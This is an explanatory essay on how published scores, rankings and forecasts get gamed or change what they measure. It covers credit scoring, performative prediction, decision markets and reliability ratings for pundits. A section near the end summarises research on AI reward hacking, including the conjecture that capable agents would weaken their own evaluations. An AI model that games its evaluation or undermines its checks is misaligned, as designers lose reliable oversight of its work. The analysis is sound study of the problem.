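Ball's model has a borrower, a bank, and a scoring company. The borrower can distort each of their features at a cost, and the bank wants to predict the borrower's quality. The scoring company combines the features into one number and wants the bank's predictions to be accurate. The company can commit to a formula, while the bank makes the best decision it can with what it sees.

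Ball proved that if the bank sees every feature, its predictions again become less accurate as borrowers' stakes rise, provided that borrowers' gaming abilities vary on every feature and no combination of those abilities is constant across borrowers. The exception for equal gaming ability is wider here, because the bank loses no accuracy as long as the total effect of gaming on its decision is the same for everyone. This can happen if, for example, borrowers who are good at distorting one feature are correspondingly bad at distorting another.

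The scoring company can sometimes improve predictions by telling the bank less. In one of Ball's examples, a borrower has two features, each equal to the borrower's quality plus an independent error. Quality and both errors have a variance of 1, and gaming ability has a standard deviation of 1 on the first feature and 2 on the second. In equilibrium, a bank that saw both features would give them weights of 0.338 and 0.285. The company's best formula uses about 0.350 and 0.273, and the lower weight on the second feature discourages borrowers from gaming it.

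If the bank could see the features behind this score, it would want to change the weights to about 0.335 and 0.289. Borrowers who expected this would go back to gaming the second feature more. But the bank sees only the total and cannot tell how much of it came from each feature. The company also has to give the first feature more weight than the data justify, to make up for giving the second less. Otherwise the bank would notice that scores varied too little and scale them up, which would restore the incentive to game.

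Under Ball's formula, the company should underweight a feature more, relative to the weight the data would justify, if people differ more in their ability to game it. Surprisingly, it should also do so if the feature is naturally more accurate, because an accurate feature starts with a large weight, and a large weight attracts more gaming. An accurate feature can still end up with a higher weight than an inaccurate one.

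The gains are small in these examples, and most of the damage from gaming remains in both. The bank's loss would be 0.333 if nobody gamed the features. With gaming, it is 0.3770 when the bank sees the features itself, 0.3764 when it sees only the company's score, and 0.3747 if it can commit to its own rule. The score achieves more of the gain possible through commitment when the features differ more. If nobody can game the first feature and the standard deviation of gaming ability on the second is 10, the score reduces the loss from 0.429 to 0.423, while commitment would reduce it to 0.422.

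This method does not help when there is only one feature. The company cannot hide that measurement, because the bank can work it out from any score that rises steadily with it. The method also fails if the bank can get the separate features elsewhere. Ball's model has only one scoring company, so it leaves open whether several competing companies could keep any of the benefit.

*Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) shows that a decision-maker can sometimes get more information from an agent by limiting how much she can observe of what the agent sends. In a large class of cases with only two possible decisions, this works as well as committing to her decisions in advance.

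Hiding the features from the bank is different from hiding the formula from borrowers. Ball notes that a secret formula may improve accuracy if it reduces everyone's return from gaming by the same amount. But borrowers may disagree about what the formula contains. Some would then game a feature heavily while others ignored it, and the score would depend partly on who had guessed right.

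## Published measures and forecasts that change what they describe

In Frankel and Kartik's model, applicants raise their test scores, but their natural action η stays the same whatever the college does. Real people and organisations are less fixed. If ambitious parents move their children to the school at the top of a published table, its pupils may really learn more the next year, and the table will have changed the school as well as the data about it. (Sociologists have described similar changes in American law schools after a magazine began to rank them.)

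### Changing the people or changing the data

The philosopher Michelson (2023), in *Reflexive Measurement*, draws this distinction for measurement in general. He calls a measurement reflexive when people's awareness of it affects what it is meant to study. Sometimes the measurement changes the phenomenon itself, as in the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, where volunteers played guards and prisoners and the experience was so harsh that the psychologist in charge ended it early. In other cases it changes only the data. For example, a voter who approves of a controversial politician may deny it to an interviewer without changing her opinion.

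This account requires people to be aware that they are being studied. Michelson imagines a researcher who counts cars at a junction and keeps stepping on the cable that powers the traffic light. This changes the traffic, but the drivers are not reacting to being studied, so the measurement is not reflexive.

Michelson's example of distorted data is the 2020 American census. President Trump had talked repeatedly about adding a question on citizenship, and according to Michelson, the number of Hispanic people who did not complete the census was more than three times as high as in 2010. He thinks Trump's remarks probably contributed, because some people feared how the government might use their answers. The size of their effect is unclear, since the 2020 census also took place during a pandemic. But if he is right, the remarks made the official record of people's ages and incomes less accurate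 without changing the ages and incomes themselves.

Statisticians often correct a biased survey by subtracting a constant from every answer. This works if everyone shifts their answers by the same amount, just as the college could recover η when all its applicants had the same gaming ability. The correction fails if some groups lie more than others or refuse to answer. Michelson therefore prefers surveys in which people have nothing to gain by lying.

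A published measure can change what it describes without improving it. For example, a school that drops history to make time for a mathematics test changes what its pupils learn, perhaps for the worse. Data can also change without gaming, as when a voter misreports their choice to a pollster out of embarrassment rather than to raise anyone's rating.

### Forecasts that come true, or don't, because people believe them

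The American sociologist Robert Merton named the best-known effect of this kind, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948. In the definition quoted in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), it begins as "a false definition of the situation" and leads to behaviour that makes it true. In Merton's parable, depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The bank then fails because it does not keep enough cash to repay everyone at once.

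A forecast can also defeat itself. If a radio station predicts a traffic jam on one road, drivers may take another and prevent the jam. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible in general, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

Two papers from 1954 showed that, under some conditions, a forecaster can allow for people's reaction to a published forecast and still be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* considered forecasts of a market price, and a paper by Herbert Simon considered election polls.

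Suppose that when a pollster forecasts a share p of the vote for a candidate, the share she actually gets is

s = 0.4 + 0.3p.

Some voters like to back a winner, so a higher forecast brings a candidate more votes. If a published forecast of p gives her a vote share of 0.4 + 0.3p, then publishing 52 per cent gives her 55.6 per cent, so the forecast is wrong. The correct forecast solves p = 0.4 + 0.3p, which gives p = 0.4/0.7, or about 57 per cent.

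Such a figure exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. A candidate's share must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so the result is at or above a forecast of 0 and at or below a forecast of 100. If the result never jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, it must equal the forecast at some point. Both papers used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that extends this reasoning to several quantities at once.

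A correct public forecast may not exist if people's response to it is discontinuous. Suppose every driver avoids a road if the forecast is that at least half of them will use it, and every driver takes it otherwise. A forecast of 50 per cent or more empties the road and a lower one fills it, so no forecast is correct. One objection to Simon's proof is that votes come in whole numbers, so an election result can never change continuously. The steps are usually too small to matter in a large electorate, but they might matter in a committee of five.

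The pollster also needs to know how strongly voters will react to the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe it. If the voters' reaction were half as strong, so that s = 0.4 + 0.15p, the correct forecast would be about 47 per cent, and a pollster who published 57 would be more than 8 points above the actual result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in his model of an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

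There can also be more than one correct forecast. In a bank run, either a forecast that nobody will withdraw their money or a forecast that everybody will could come true. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite, like the drivers, "hermits". In his model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when a private one would have been wrong, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

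There is good evidence that published standings affect votes, although the direction can vary. Pons and Tricaud studied 22,557 French parliamentary and local elections and found that candidate rankings influenced both strategic decisions and the *bandwagon effect*, in which people move towards the leader, according to UCLA Anderson Review. *Public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies* notes that people may also adopt a policy view because a poll shows that most others hold it. Forecasts could instead hurt a favourite if her supporters think she has already won and don't vote, and Michelson cites research on whether election forecasts reduce turnout.

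None of this is gaming. In the example, the voters who join the leading side do vote for the candidate, so the forecast of 57 per cent is correct, and they have no stake in the forecast. It would be gaming if her campaign paid for a misleading poll to start a bandwagon. The bandwagon effect gives the campaign a reason to do this, but the effect exists whether or not anyone exploits it.

### Predictions that change their own data

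Banks, hospitals and websites now use statistical models to make such forecasts about individuals, and they retrain the models as new data come in. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this situation mathematically. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

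Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when the bank uses that model. The ordinary way to judge a model is by its average error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead define the *performative risk*,

PR(θ) = average error of model θ on data from D(θ).

θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the people it predicts. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that results from using it. A bank that retrains a stable model on the latest data will get the same model back.

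A version of the paper's coin-flip example shows the difference. Suppose the bank has two equal-sized groups of applicants for a very risky loan. Its model predicts that a share 0.5 + θ of the riskier group will default and a share 0.5 − θ of the safer group. Because predictions affect interest rates, the shares that actually default are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

| Model | θ | Predicted defaults, riskier group | Actual defaults, riskier group | Average squared error |
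|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The first model does not account for the effect of its own predictions. If the bank retrains it repeatedly, the prediction for the riskier group rises from 70 to 74 per cent, then to 74.8, and settles at 75, where it is correct.

The optimal model overstates the riskier group's defaults by nearly 7 points, yet its average error is lower. The error is measured on individual borrowers, who either default or repay, and their outcomes are harder to predict when the chance of default is near 50 per cent. The exaggerated predictions push the riskier group further towards default and the safer group further towards repayment, which makes both groups easier to predict. This reduces the average error by more than the exaggeration adds to it.

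A bank that cared only about predictive accuracy would therefore drive some riskier borrowers into default. In this symmetrical example, the safer group's defaults fall by the same amount, but the borrowers made worse off were already in trouble. The bank's average error is itself a measure, and the bank can lower it without making better loans. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* makes the related point that when forecasters are paid more for accuracy and their forecasts affect the outcome, the most profitable forecast may not be one that comes true.

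### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The number γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards on either side of the best model, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change. If people react weakly and the best model is clearly better than its neighbours, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one.

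For someone who forecasts a single number and wants to minimise squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition is that raising the forecast by one point moves the outcome by less than one point. In the election example it moves by 0.3 points, so a pollster who kept publishing the latest result as the next forecast would reach 57 per cent quickly. Suppose instead that the share of drivers who take a road is 1 − p when the forecast is p. The correct forecast is 50 per cent. But a forecaster who starts at 40 per cent will see 60 per cent of drivers take the road, then publish 60 and see 40, and will keep alternating between the two. The 1954 results guarantee that a correct forecast exists, but trial and error may not find it.

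If the error also changes only gradually with the data, the stable and optimal settings are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the error changes. The two settings are therefore close when people react weakly, but can be far apart when people react strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops ways to search for the optimal model directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the optimal model need not be the best one for the data it produces, so a bank that adopts it will be tempted to retrain it.

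In these terms, the college's equilibrium weight of 0.68 is a stable rule, and the 0.59 it would commit to is the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of their framework, which also covers borrowers who would like to be predicted to repay but cannot afford the interest.

It assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. This is doubtful if applicants need several years to learn how a score works, in which case a rule that looked stable in its first year might not be stable in its fifth.

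Perdomo's later paper removed the requirement that people react smoothly by letting the forecaster choose at random. On the road that empties at a forecast of 50 per cent, the forecaster could toss a coin each morning and publish either 50 or 49.9. The road would be empty on about half the days and full on the others, so forecasts of about 50 per cent would be right on average. He proved that a forecaster can efficiently learn to pass a chosen set of checks of this kind without knowing in advance how people will react. But a driver who noticed whether the forecast was 49.9 or 50 would know whether the road would be full or empty that day.

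Perdomo warns that such forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still be poor. In an extreme case, each pupil's chance of passing an exam equals whatever the school forecasts. If the school forecasts 50 per cent for everyone, about half will pass, so the forecast is accurate in this sense. Yet its average squared error is 0.25, the largest possible here, because it gives no clue about which pupils will pass. Forecasts of 100 per cent or 0 for everyone would have no error, though a forecast of 0 would make every pupil fail.

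### Forecasts that someone acts on

An official may react to a forecast when making a decision. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that when a forecaster knows a policy maker will use the forecast, the forecast is generally biased, even if the forecaster wants only to be accurate.

Suppose inflation will be 10 per cent if the central bank does nothing. The bank may ignore the forecast, or it may cut inflation by 2 points for every point forecast, and the forecaster thinks these equally likely. If she forecasts 5 per cent, inflation will be either 10 or 0. That averages 5, so her forecast is unbiased, but she is always wrong by 5 points and her average squared error is 25. If she forecasts 4, inflation will be either 10 or 2. That averages 6, so her forecast is 2 points too low on average, but her average squared error is only 20. The bank reacts less to a lower forecast, which makes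 inflation easier to predict. Someone who checked her record might accuse her of bias or incompetence when she was trying to be accurate.

Market prices can also lose information when governments act on them, as the economists Philip Bond and Itay Goldstein argued in 2015. Prices are informative partly because traders can profit from finding out what a company is worth. Suppose a bank's shares are worth 100 if it is sound and 60 if it is in trouble. A trader who discovers the trouble early can gain up to 40 a share by selling before the price falls. If the government watches the price and rescues troubled banks with aid worth 30 a share, a troubled bank's shares end up worth 90, and the trader can gain only 10. If research costs 20 a share, it is no longer worth doing, and the government can no longer learn of the trouble from the price, even though nobody has manipulated it. A government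 may do better to commit to relying on prices a little less than seems justified, much as the college gains by giving its test less weight.

### Markets that choose the action

Some economists have proposed *decision markets*, in which people bet on what would happen under each option and a manager picks the option with the best forecast. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that choosing this way changes what the forecasters want to report.

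*Proper scoring rules* are payments designed so that an expert who cannot influence the outcome earns most, on average, by reporting her true belief. One such rule pays 1 − (y − p)², where p is the forecast chance of success and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose a manager uses an expert's forecasts to choose between two projects, and the expert thinks that project A has a 60 per cent chance of success and project B only 10 per cent. If she says so, the manager chooses A, and she can expect to earn 0.76. If she claims that A's chance is only 5 per cent, the manager chooses B. Her forecast for B is honest, and she can expect to earn 0.91 because B is very likely to fail. Nobody will test her false forecast for A, because A does not go ahead. She has no stake in either project, but the payment makes her prefer the one whose outcome is easier to predict.

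Othman and Sandholm found payments that avoid this problem when a single expert advises a manager who always picks the option with the highest forecast. For instance, for a forecast of p, the manager could pay the expert 2p − p² if the project succeeds and charge her p² if it fails. An honest expert then earns p² on average, which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, so she wants the manager to choose the better project.

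Markets bring the problem back, because each trader earns money by correcting a price that others have set. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* gives an example in which a manager will hire one of two candidates. Contracts on each candidate pay out only if the manager hires that person, and otherwise traders get their money back. Suppose candidate A trades at $0.50 and candidate B at $0.80, and an expert thinks B's price is right but A is worth $0.70. If he leaves B's price alone, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing from what he knows about A. He can instead buy A until its price reaches $0.70 and sell B until its price falls below that. The manager then hires A, the worse candidate, and the expert expects to profit on the A contracts he bought cheaply. Pushing down B's price costs him nothing, because trades in B are refunded.

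The trick works only if some markets are voided and prices determine which ones. Chen, Kash and Ruberry found that a manager who wants traders to have a strict incentive to be honest about every option must give each option some chance of being chosen. For example, the manager could hire the favourite with 95 per cent probability and the other candidate with 5 per cent, and multiply payments by 20 when the other candidate is hired. A trader's expected profit on each candidate would then no longer depend on who was the favourite. But the manager would have to hire the candidate who looked worse one time in twenty, and backing out would restore the traders' reason to lie. Chen and colleagues also show that asking one expert to recommend an action can often avoid the need for random choices.

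### Tampering with the result

A trader can also profit by changing the event itself, or the record that the market uses to settle bets. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and trades at $0.05. Someone who buys 20,000 contracts for $1,000 gains $19,000 if the event occurs. If he can bring it about, or make the official record say that it happened, for less than $19,000, he makes a profit. Pushing a price away from the truth usually loses money when the market settles, unless the trader can also tamper with the result.

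The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, publishes an online map of the front line in Ukraine for people who want to follow the war. The prediction market Polymarket used the map to settle bets on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad, which gave bettors a financial interest in where the map placed the line. In November 2025, the institute announced that someone had made an unauthorised edit to the map around the time one of these bets was due to settle, and that it had removed the edit. The timing suggests a connection with the betting, but the institute's statement gave no motive.

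## The argument that gaming is structural, premise by premise

Whoever edited the map of Myrnohrad broke the rules, and officials in Hanoi made an avoidable mistake when they paid for tails instead of whole rats. Such cases suggest that honest people and careful designers could prevent gaming. The structural argument denies this. It claims that gaming arises from the position that public measurement puts people in, even if nobody means harm and nobody has designed the measure badly. A reconstruction of the argument has five premises:

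1. Other people treat those measured according to the public mirror.
2. Those measured can influence the data behind it.
3. They can learn what changes their reading.
4. At least one way of raising the reading is cheaper than improving.
5. Enough of them respond to this, or those who happen to have high readings prosper and replace the rest.

If all five are true, the argument concludes, gaming persists in equilibrium without malice or a design slip.

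*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes several tools to help people judge what to trust. One of them, a browser tool that rates public figures on their reliability, serves as a test case here. It would collect a figure's past statements, take a dated sample of claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check whether the factual claims agree with primary sources, whether the predictions came true and whether the figure kept the promises on time. Readers would see a rating for each type of claim, and a health warning next to unreliable figures.

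The goal is for readers to get reliable information from public figures, and the rating is the measure. Forethought says early prototypes exist, but the tool is still mainly a proposal, so any claim about how public figures would respond is an inference from its design.

### Whether anyone acts on the ratings

Forethought itself doubts that most people would seek out such ratings. It suggests building them into websites people already use, or selling them to finance companies that trade on what firms say. Employers might also want to know whose predictions are worth hearing.

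Politicians have no reason to game a rating that nobody uses, but such a rating would also do little good. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from public figures becoming more honest, not from readers looking things up. The ratings can discourage lying only if public figures care how they score, and those who care also have a reason to look more reliable than they are.

The stakes would probably vary widely. A chief executive whose share price reacts to her rating has more to gain than a columnist whose readers want to be entertained.

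### Control over the record

Most public figures can choose which forecasts to make, even though they cannot make them come true. Suppose a pundit makes 100 predictions a year. She gets 95 per cent of her 60 safe predictions right and half of her 40 bold ones, so her rating is 77 per cent. If she stops making bold predictions, her rating rises to 95 per cent, although she knows no more than before.

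Whether this is gaming depends on what the ratings are for. She has improved if readers only want fewer false statements from her, but if they want to learn things they did not know, they have lost 20 correct bold predictions a year.

She can also be vague. Forethought suggests scoring a vague claim by a weighted average over its plausible interpretations. Suppose she writes that the economy will struggle next year. This could mean a recession (30 per cent likely), slower growth (60 per cent likely) or trouble in some industries (practically certain). With equal weights, her expected score is about 63 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if she had plainly predicted a recession.

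Forethought warns that ratings could encourage public figures to be boring or to delete statements that have aged badly. It proposes recording who makes interesting claims and who deletes statements. This would probably make both tactics less attractive, but pundits can influence the new measures too, for instance by presenting a safe claim as daring.

### Learning what moves a score

Forethought wants anyone to be able to inspect the method, so that readers trust the ratings and the organisation is less likely to be sued. Public figures could read it as well. Even if the method were secret, they might still work out how to score well by asking a language model for advice.

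Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested such advice in five simulated settings, each with 1,000 simulated people who wanted a higher score from a rule they could not see. These people got advice from three OpenAI models on how to divide their effort, for example between gaining education and learning computer skills. The researchers compared the results with those of a standard formula that assumes people know roughly how the rule responds to each change. The table gives the average gains on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how much people's qualifications improved, assuming the rule judges qualifications correctly.

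| Setting | Score gain, formula | Score gain, GPT-5's advice | Gain in qualification, GPT-5's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.312 | 0.308 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.179 | 0.170 |

GPT-5's advice sometimes did better than the formula because the formula weighs the gain against the effort required, while the models sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth.

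The loan result is the exception. The formula allocated most of the effort to increasing the number of property loans, which raised scores without making people noticeably more likely to repay. GPT-5's advice was mainly to reduce debt, use less of the available credit and earn more, which is sensible but barely changed the score. The experiment suggests that people can do well under a hidden rule when it rewards common-sense behaviour, but may miss its quirks.

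All the participants were simulated, and they followed the advice exactly. Still, the premise seems to hold for the reliability ratings. A public figure would know the method and could probably ask a similar language model to score several wordings of a claim before choosing one.

### Whether gaming is cheaper than improving

The same experiment gives little support to the claim that gaming is the easy way to a higher score. In four of the five settings, nearly all the gain from GPT-5's advice counted as improvement. This is partly because of how Xie and colleagues set up the test. In the income and law school settings, they treated every feature people could change as a real qualification, and in the public assistance setting, people became better qualified by lowering their income.

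Whether gaming the reliability ratings is easier than improving probably depends on the type of claim. A pundit can add a safe prediction to her record in seconds, while learning to forecast better could take years. But checking a fact before repeating it may take only a few minutes and might well be easier than disguising the error afterwards. The ratings could therefore lead public figures to check their facts more carefully but also to be more evasive when they talk about the future.

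Gaming must also benefit the person being measured more than doing nothing would. If a perfect rating would bring a columnist only three more readers, she may not bother to game it, however easy that is.

Good design can also make the premise false. In the earlier example, when the school added exam and homework marks together, an hour of study added more to a student's total than an hour of cheating. The structural argument needs evidence that no such design is available, but the premise is only an assertion that none is.

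The expected penalty for gaming also depends on how many other people do it. Forethought contrasts a society where most public statements are honest with one where lying is unremarkable, and thinks that either can sustain itself. Suppose a politician gains 1 from a false claim and loses 5 if it is exposed. If lies are rare, journalists may have time to expose half of them, so the average loss is 2.5, which is more than the gain. If lies are common, journalists may expose only one in twenty, so the average loss falls to 0.25 and politicians keep lying.

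Forethought hopes that making claims easy to check would make society more honest. The same politicians, with the same stakes, would then game less. However, checking works better against lies than against vague or safe claims, which are not false and give journalists little to expose.

### Selection without intent

Some public figures would ignore their ratings. The argument can allow for this, because a measure can change a population even if no individual responds to it.

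Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled this process among scientists in *The natural selection of bad science* (2016). Their simulated laboratories differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false findings. A more careful laboratory completes fewer studies, and positive findings are easier to publish. Laboratories with many publications are more likely to produce new laboratories, which copy their methods with small random changes. Average effort falls because careful laboratories leave fewer successors, even though no laboratory decides to lower its standards.

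In the model, a laboratory that detects a share W of real effects and makes an effort e reports an effect that isn't there with probability

W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Suppose W is 0.8. With an effort of 75, the laboratory reports an effect in 5 per cent of cases where there is none. With an effort of 10, this increases to 27 per cent. If one in ten of the ideas it tests is true, the share of its positive findings that are false rises from 36 to 75 per cent. Smaldino and McElreath found that letting laboratories check one another's results slowed the decline but did not stop it.

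They also gathered reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, spanning about six decades. Average power in the social and behavioural sciences was only 24 per cent for small effects and had not improved, despite repeated warnings. This suggests that scientists had little incentive to use better methods, but the steady decline that the model predicts would have been stronger evidence.

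Something similar could happen to the pundits. Suppose half the audience follows cautious pundits and half follows bold ones, and no pundit changes style. If the cautious pundits' higher ratings make their audience grow 10 per cent faster each year, they will have about 72 per cent of the audience after ten years. The average rating, weighted by audience, will have risen even though nobody tried to raise it.

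Selection can also spread good habits. If pundits who check their facts get better ratings and lose nothing by it, fact-checking will become more common. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, standards fall because taking more care reduces output. Selection can therefore produce gaming without anyone intending it, but only if gaming takes less effort than improving.

*The Mirror Trap*, an essay on an online forum, tells a parable of this drift within one career. A sculptor gradually comes to carve whatever visitors applaud, and they applaud whatever resembles his earlier work. One commenter objected that real audiences would get bored. The parable illustrates how people might drift without noticing, but it is not evidence that they do.

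### Four different conclusions

People often confuse four different claims: that some gaming occurs, that the measure loses information, that it becomes worthless, and that publishing it does more harm than good. Suppose a tool rates 100 pundits, 50 good ones whose claims are right 80 per cent of the time and 50 poor ones whose claims are right 60 per cent of the time. Without gaming, their ratings match these figures.

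| Who games | Ratings of good pundits | Ratings of poor pundits | What the ratings reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 60 | Who is good |
| Everyone, by 10 points | 90 | 70 | Who is good |
| Half of each group, by 20 points | 80 or 100 | 60 or 80 | Who is good, except among those rated 80 |
| Only poor pundits, by 20 points | 80 | 80 | Nothing |
| Only poor pundits, by 25 points | 80 | 85 | Who is good, if readers know to reverse the order |

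All five premises can be true whenever anyone in this table games the ratings, so they support the claim that some gaming occurs if the reward is large enough. They do not settle any of the other three claims.

As with the college's test scores, the ratings usually lose information only if some pundits game more than others. Even then, they lose none if better pundits always find it easier to get a high rating, as in Spence's model. Public figures probably differ in their ability to game the ratings, since some have press officers and lawyers to vet their statements, so some loss of information seems likely.

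Making the ratings worthless takes much more, because gaming has to remove every connection between rating and reliability. It tends to stop short of that, because readers who expect inflated ratings rely on them less, as the college did with its test, and this leaves less to gain from inflating them.

To show that publishing ratings does net harm, one has to compare it with not publishing them. Suppose that without ratings readers choose pundits at random, and 70 per cent of the claims they read are right. If only poor pundits game their ratings, raising them by 25 points, readers who trust the ratings choose the poor pundits, and only 60 per cent of the claims they read are right. But suppose publication also makes all pundits more careful, raising their reliability by 15 points. Poor pundits are then right 75 per cent of the time, so even the misled readers are better off than they would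 be without ratings. A full comparison would also count the time pundits spend on gaming and the bold forecasts they no longer make.

The harm is greater if readers keep trusting unreliable ratings. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this risk "trust lock-in". A tool that gains trust early may keep it because widely used tools seem trustworthy and because the tool may recommend itself over its rivals. Forethought considers this the main concern for tools that track misinformation.

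### A theorem about voting

The best-known proof that good design cannot rule out manipulation comes from voting theory. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 each proved a version of it. Suppose a rule picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, voters may rank the candidates in any order, and at least three candidates can win. Then either one voter always gets his way, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting his ranking.

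For example, four people vote for A, four for B and one for C, and ties go to A, so A wins. The ninth voter likes C best but prefers B to A, so he does better by voting for B, who then wins by five votes to four. No voter has to be malicious, and if the rule were changed, the same problem would arise with another set of votes.

The conditions are essential. Majority rule between two candidates gives nobody a reason to lie, and neither does choosing the winner by drawing one ballot at random. Limiting what voters can want can also remove the reason to lie. Suppose five people want a room at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 degrees, and each prefers the result to be as close as possible to their own figure. If the thermostat uses the average, the person who wants 40 can raise the temperature from 30 to 40 by claiming to want 90. If it uses the median, the middle figure, the temperature stays at 30 for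 any claim she makes above 30.

The theorem also proves only that there is at least one situation in which a voter can gain by lying. It does not show how often such situations arise, or whether the result would be worse for everyone else. And it covers rules based entirely on what interested people report. A reliability rating can compare a pundit's forecast with what happened, so the theorem does not show that pundits can always manipulate it.

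### Distortion as an equilibrium

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes a broader claim about AI systems. An AI system that games its evaluation, or "reward hacks", gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The paper assumes that good work has several qualities, that the evaluation rewards only some of them, and that the system responds to the evaluation and has limited resources. It then proves that the system never puts more effort into the unmeasured qualities than is best for the designer, and usually puts in less.

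Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two equally important qualities, and the value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. Dividing the time equally gives a total value of 4.47. If the evaluation covers only the first quality, so that the agent cares half as much about the second, the agent spends 8 hours on the first and 2 on the second. The total falls to 4.24, a loss of about 5 per cent.

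This is the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described for teachers, as Wang and Huang acknowledge. Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable, but the model needs more assumptions than their general statement suggests. It assumes that the best plan spends some time on the unmeasured quality, since otherwise neglecting that quality does no harm. It also assumes that some qualities do not affect the score at all. A single number can depend on every quality in the right proportions, and rewarding it would cause no distortion.

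The model's benchmark is the best possible division of effort, not what would happen without an evaluation. In the model, an agent who wasn't evaluated would divide its time perfectly, because it always uses all 10 hours and still cares somewhat about the goal. This leaves out the usual reason for measuring people, which is to get them to make an effort, so the model cannot show that a measure does more harm than good.

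A second proposition concerns AI systems that use many tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities to check may grow with the square of the number of tools. There might be 55 qualities with 10 tools and 5,050 with 100. If designers can check only five per tool, it follows that coverage falls from 91 to 10 per cent.

Wang and Huang's model does not support their further claim that the distortion keeps growing as coverage shrinks. In the example above, the loss is about 5 per cent when the evaluation covers half the qualities and 0.5 per cent when it covers one in a hundred. When almost nothing is measured, the agent has little reason to favour one quality over another.

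They also make two conjectures, for which they give only partial arguments. The first is that an agent that becomes capable enough will start to weaken the evaluation itself. The second is that making the agent more capable could therefore, over some range, leave its designers worse off.

### Misreporting that costs the regulator nothing

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) proves that gaming can be unavoidable without harming the decision. In its model, an agent reports how likely a project is to succeed. A scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, and a regulator uses the same report to decide whether to approve the project.

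In their main example, the regulator wants to approve projects with at least a 40 per cent chance of success. Agents gain 0.09 from approval but lose the square of the difference between the chance they report and the chance they believe. The regulator requires a report of at least 70 per cent. An agent who believes the chance is 40 per cent would have to exaggerate by 0.3, and so lose exactly the 0.09 that approval is worth. Reporting 70 per cent or more is therefore worthwhile for agents with better projects but not for those with worse ones. The regulator approves exactly the right projects, even though every agent with a belief between 40 and 70 per cent exaggerates.

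Both claims are theorems that hold as long as approval is not worth too much, which in the example means no more than 0.36. The rule that is best for the regulator always gives some agents a reason to misreport, and a suitable cutoff still sorts them perfectly. The regulator must also know how much agents value approval, and all agents must value it equally. For an agent who valued approval at 0.16, getting it would make up for what he lost by reporting 70 per cent when his project had only a 30 per cent chance.

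The exaggeration does matter to anyone else who uses the reports. If beliefs are evenly spread, the agents who report exactly 70 per cent have an average belief of 55 per cent. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a clinician who acts on a triage score that was also used to make an earlier decision. Public measures usually have many readers who make different decisions, so a single adjusted cutoff will rarely suit them all.

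### Manipulations that cancel out

Exaggerations can also offset one another. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a platform that combines people's stated opinions into a consensus. Each person wants the consensus to be close to their own opinion, but incurs a penalty for saying something they do not believe.

Suppose two people have equal influence and their true opinions are −1 and 1. If lying is equally hard for both, they report −1.5 and 1.5 in equilibrium. Both have exaggerated, but the average is still 0. If lying becomes a quarter as hard for the second person, the reports become about −1.67 and 2.33, and the average moves to 0.33.

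By the general theorem, the consensus is correct exactly when people's power to manipulate it, relative to their influence, is uncorrelated with their opinions. Individual reports are wrong even when the consensus is correct, and a platform that took them at face value would overestimate how divided people are. The reliability tool would publish a rating for each person, so one pundit's inflated rating would not offset the error in another's.

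### Whether decay is inevitable

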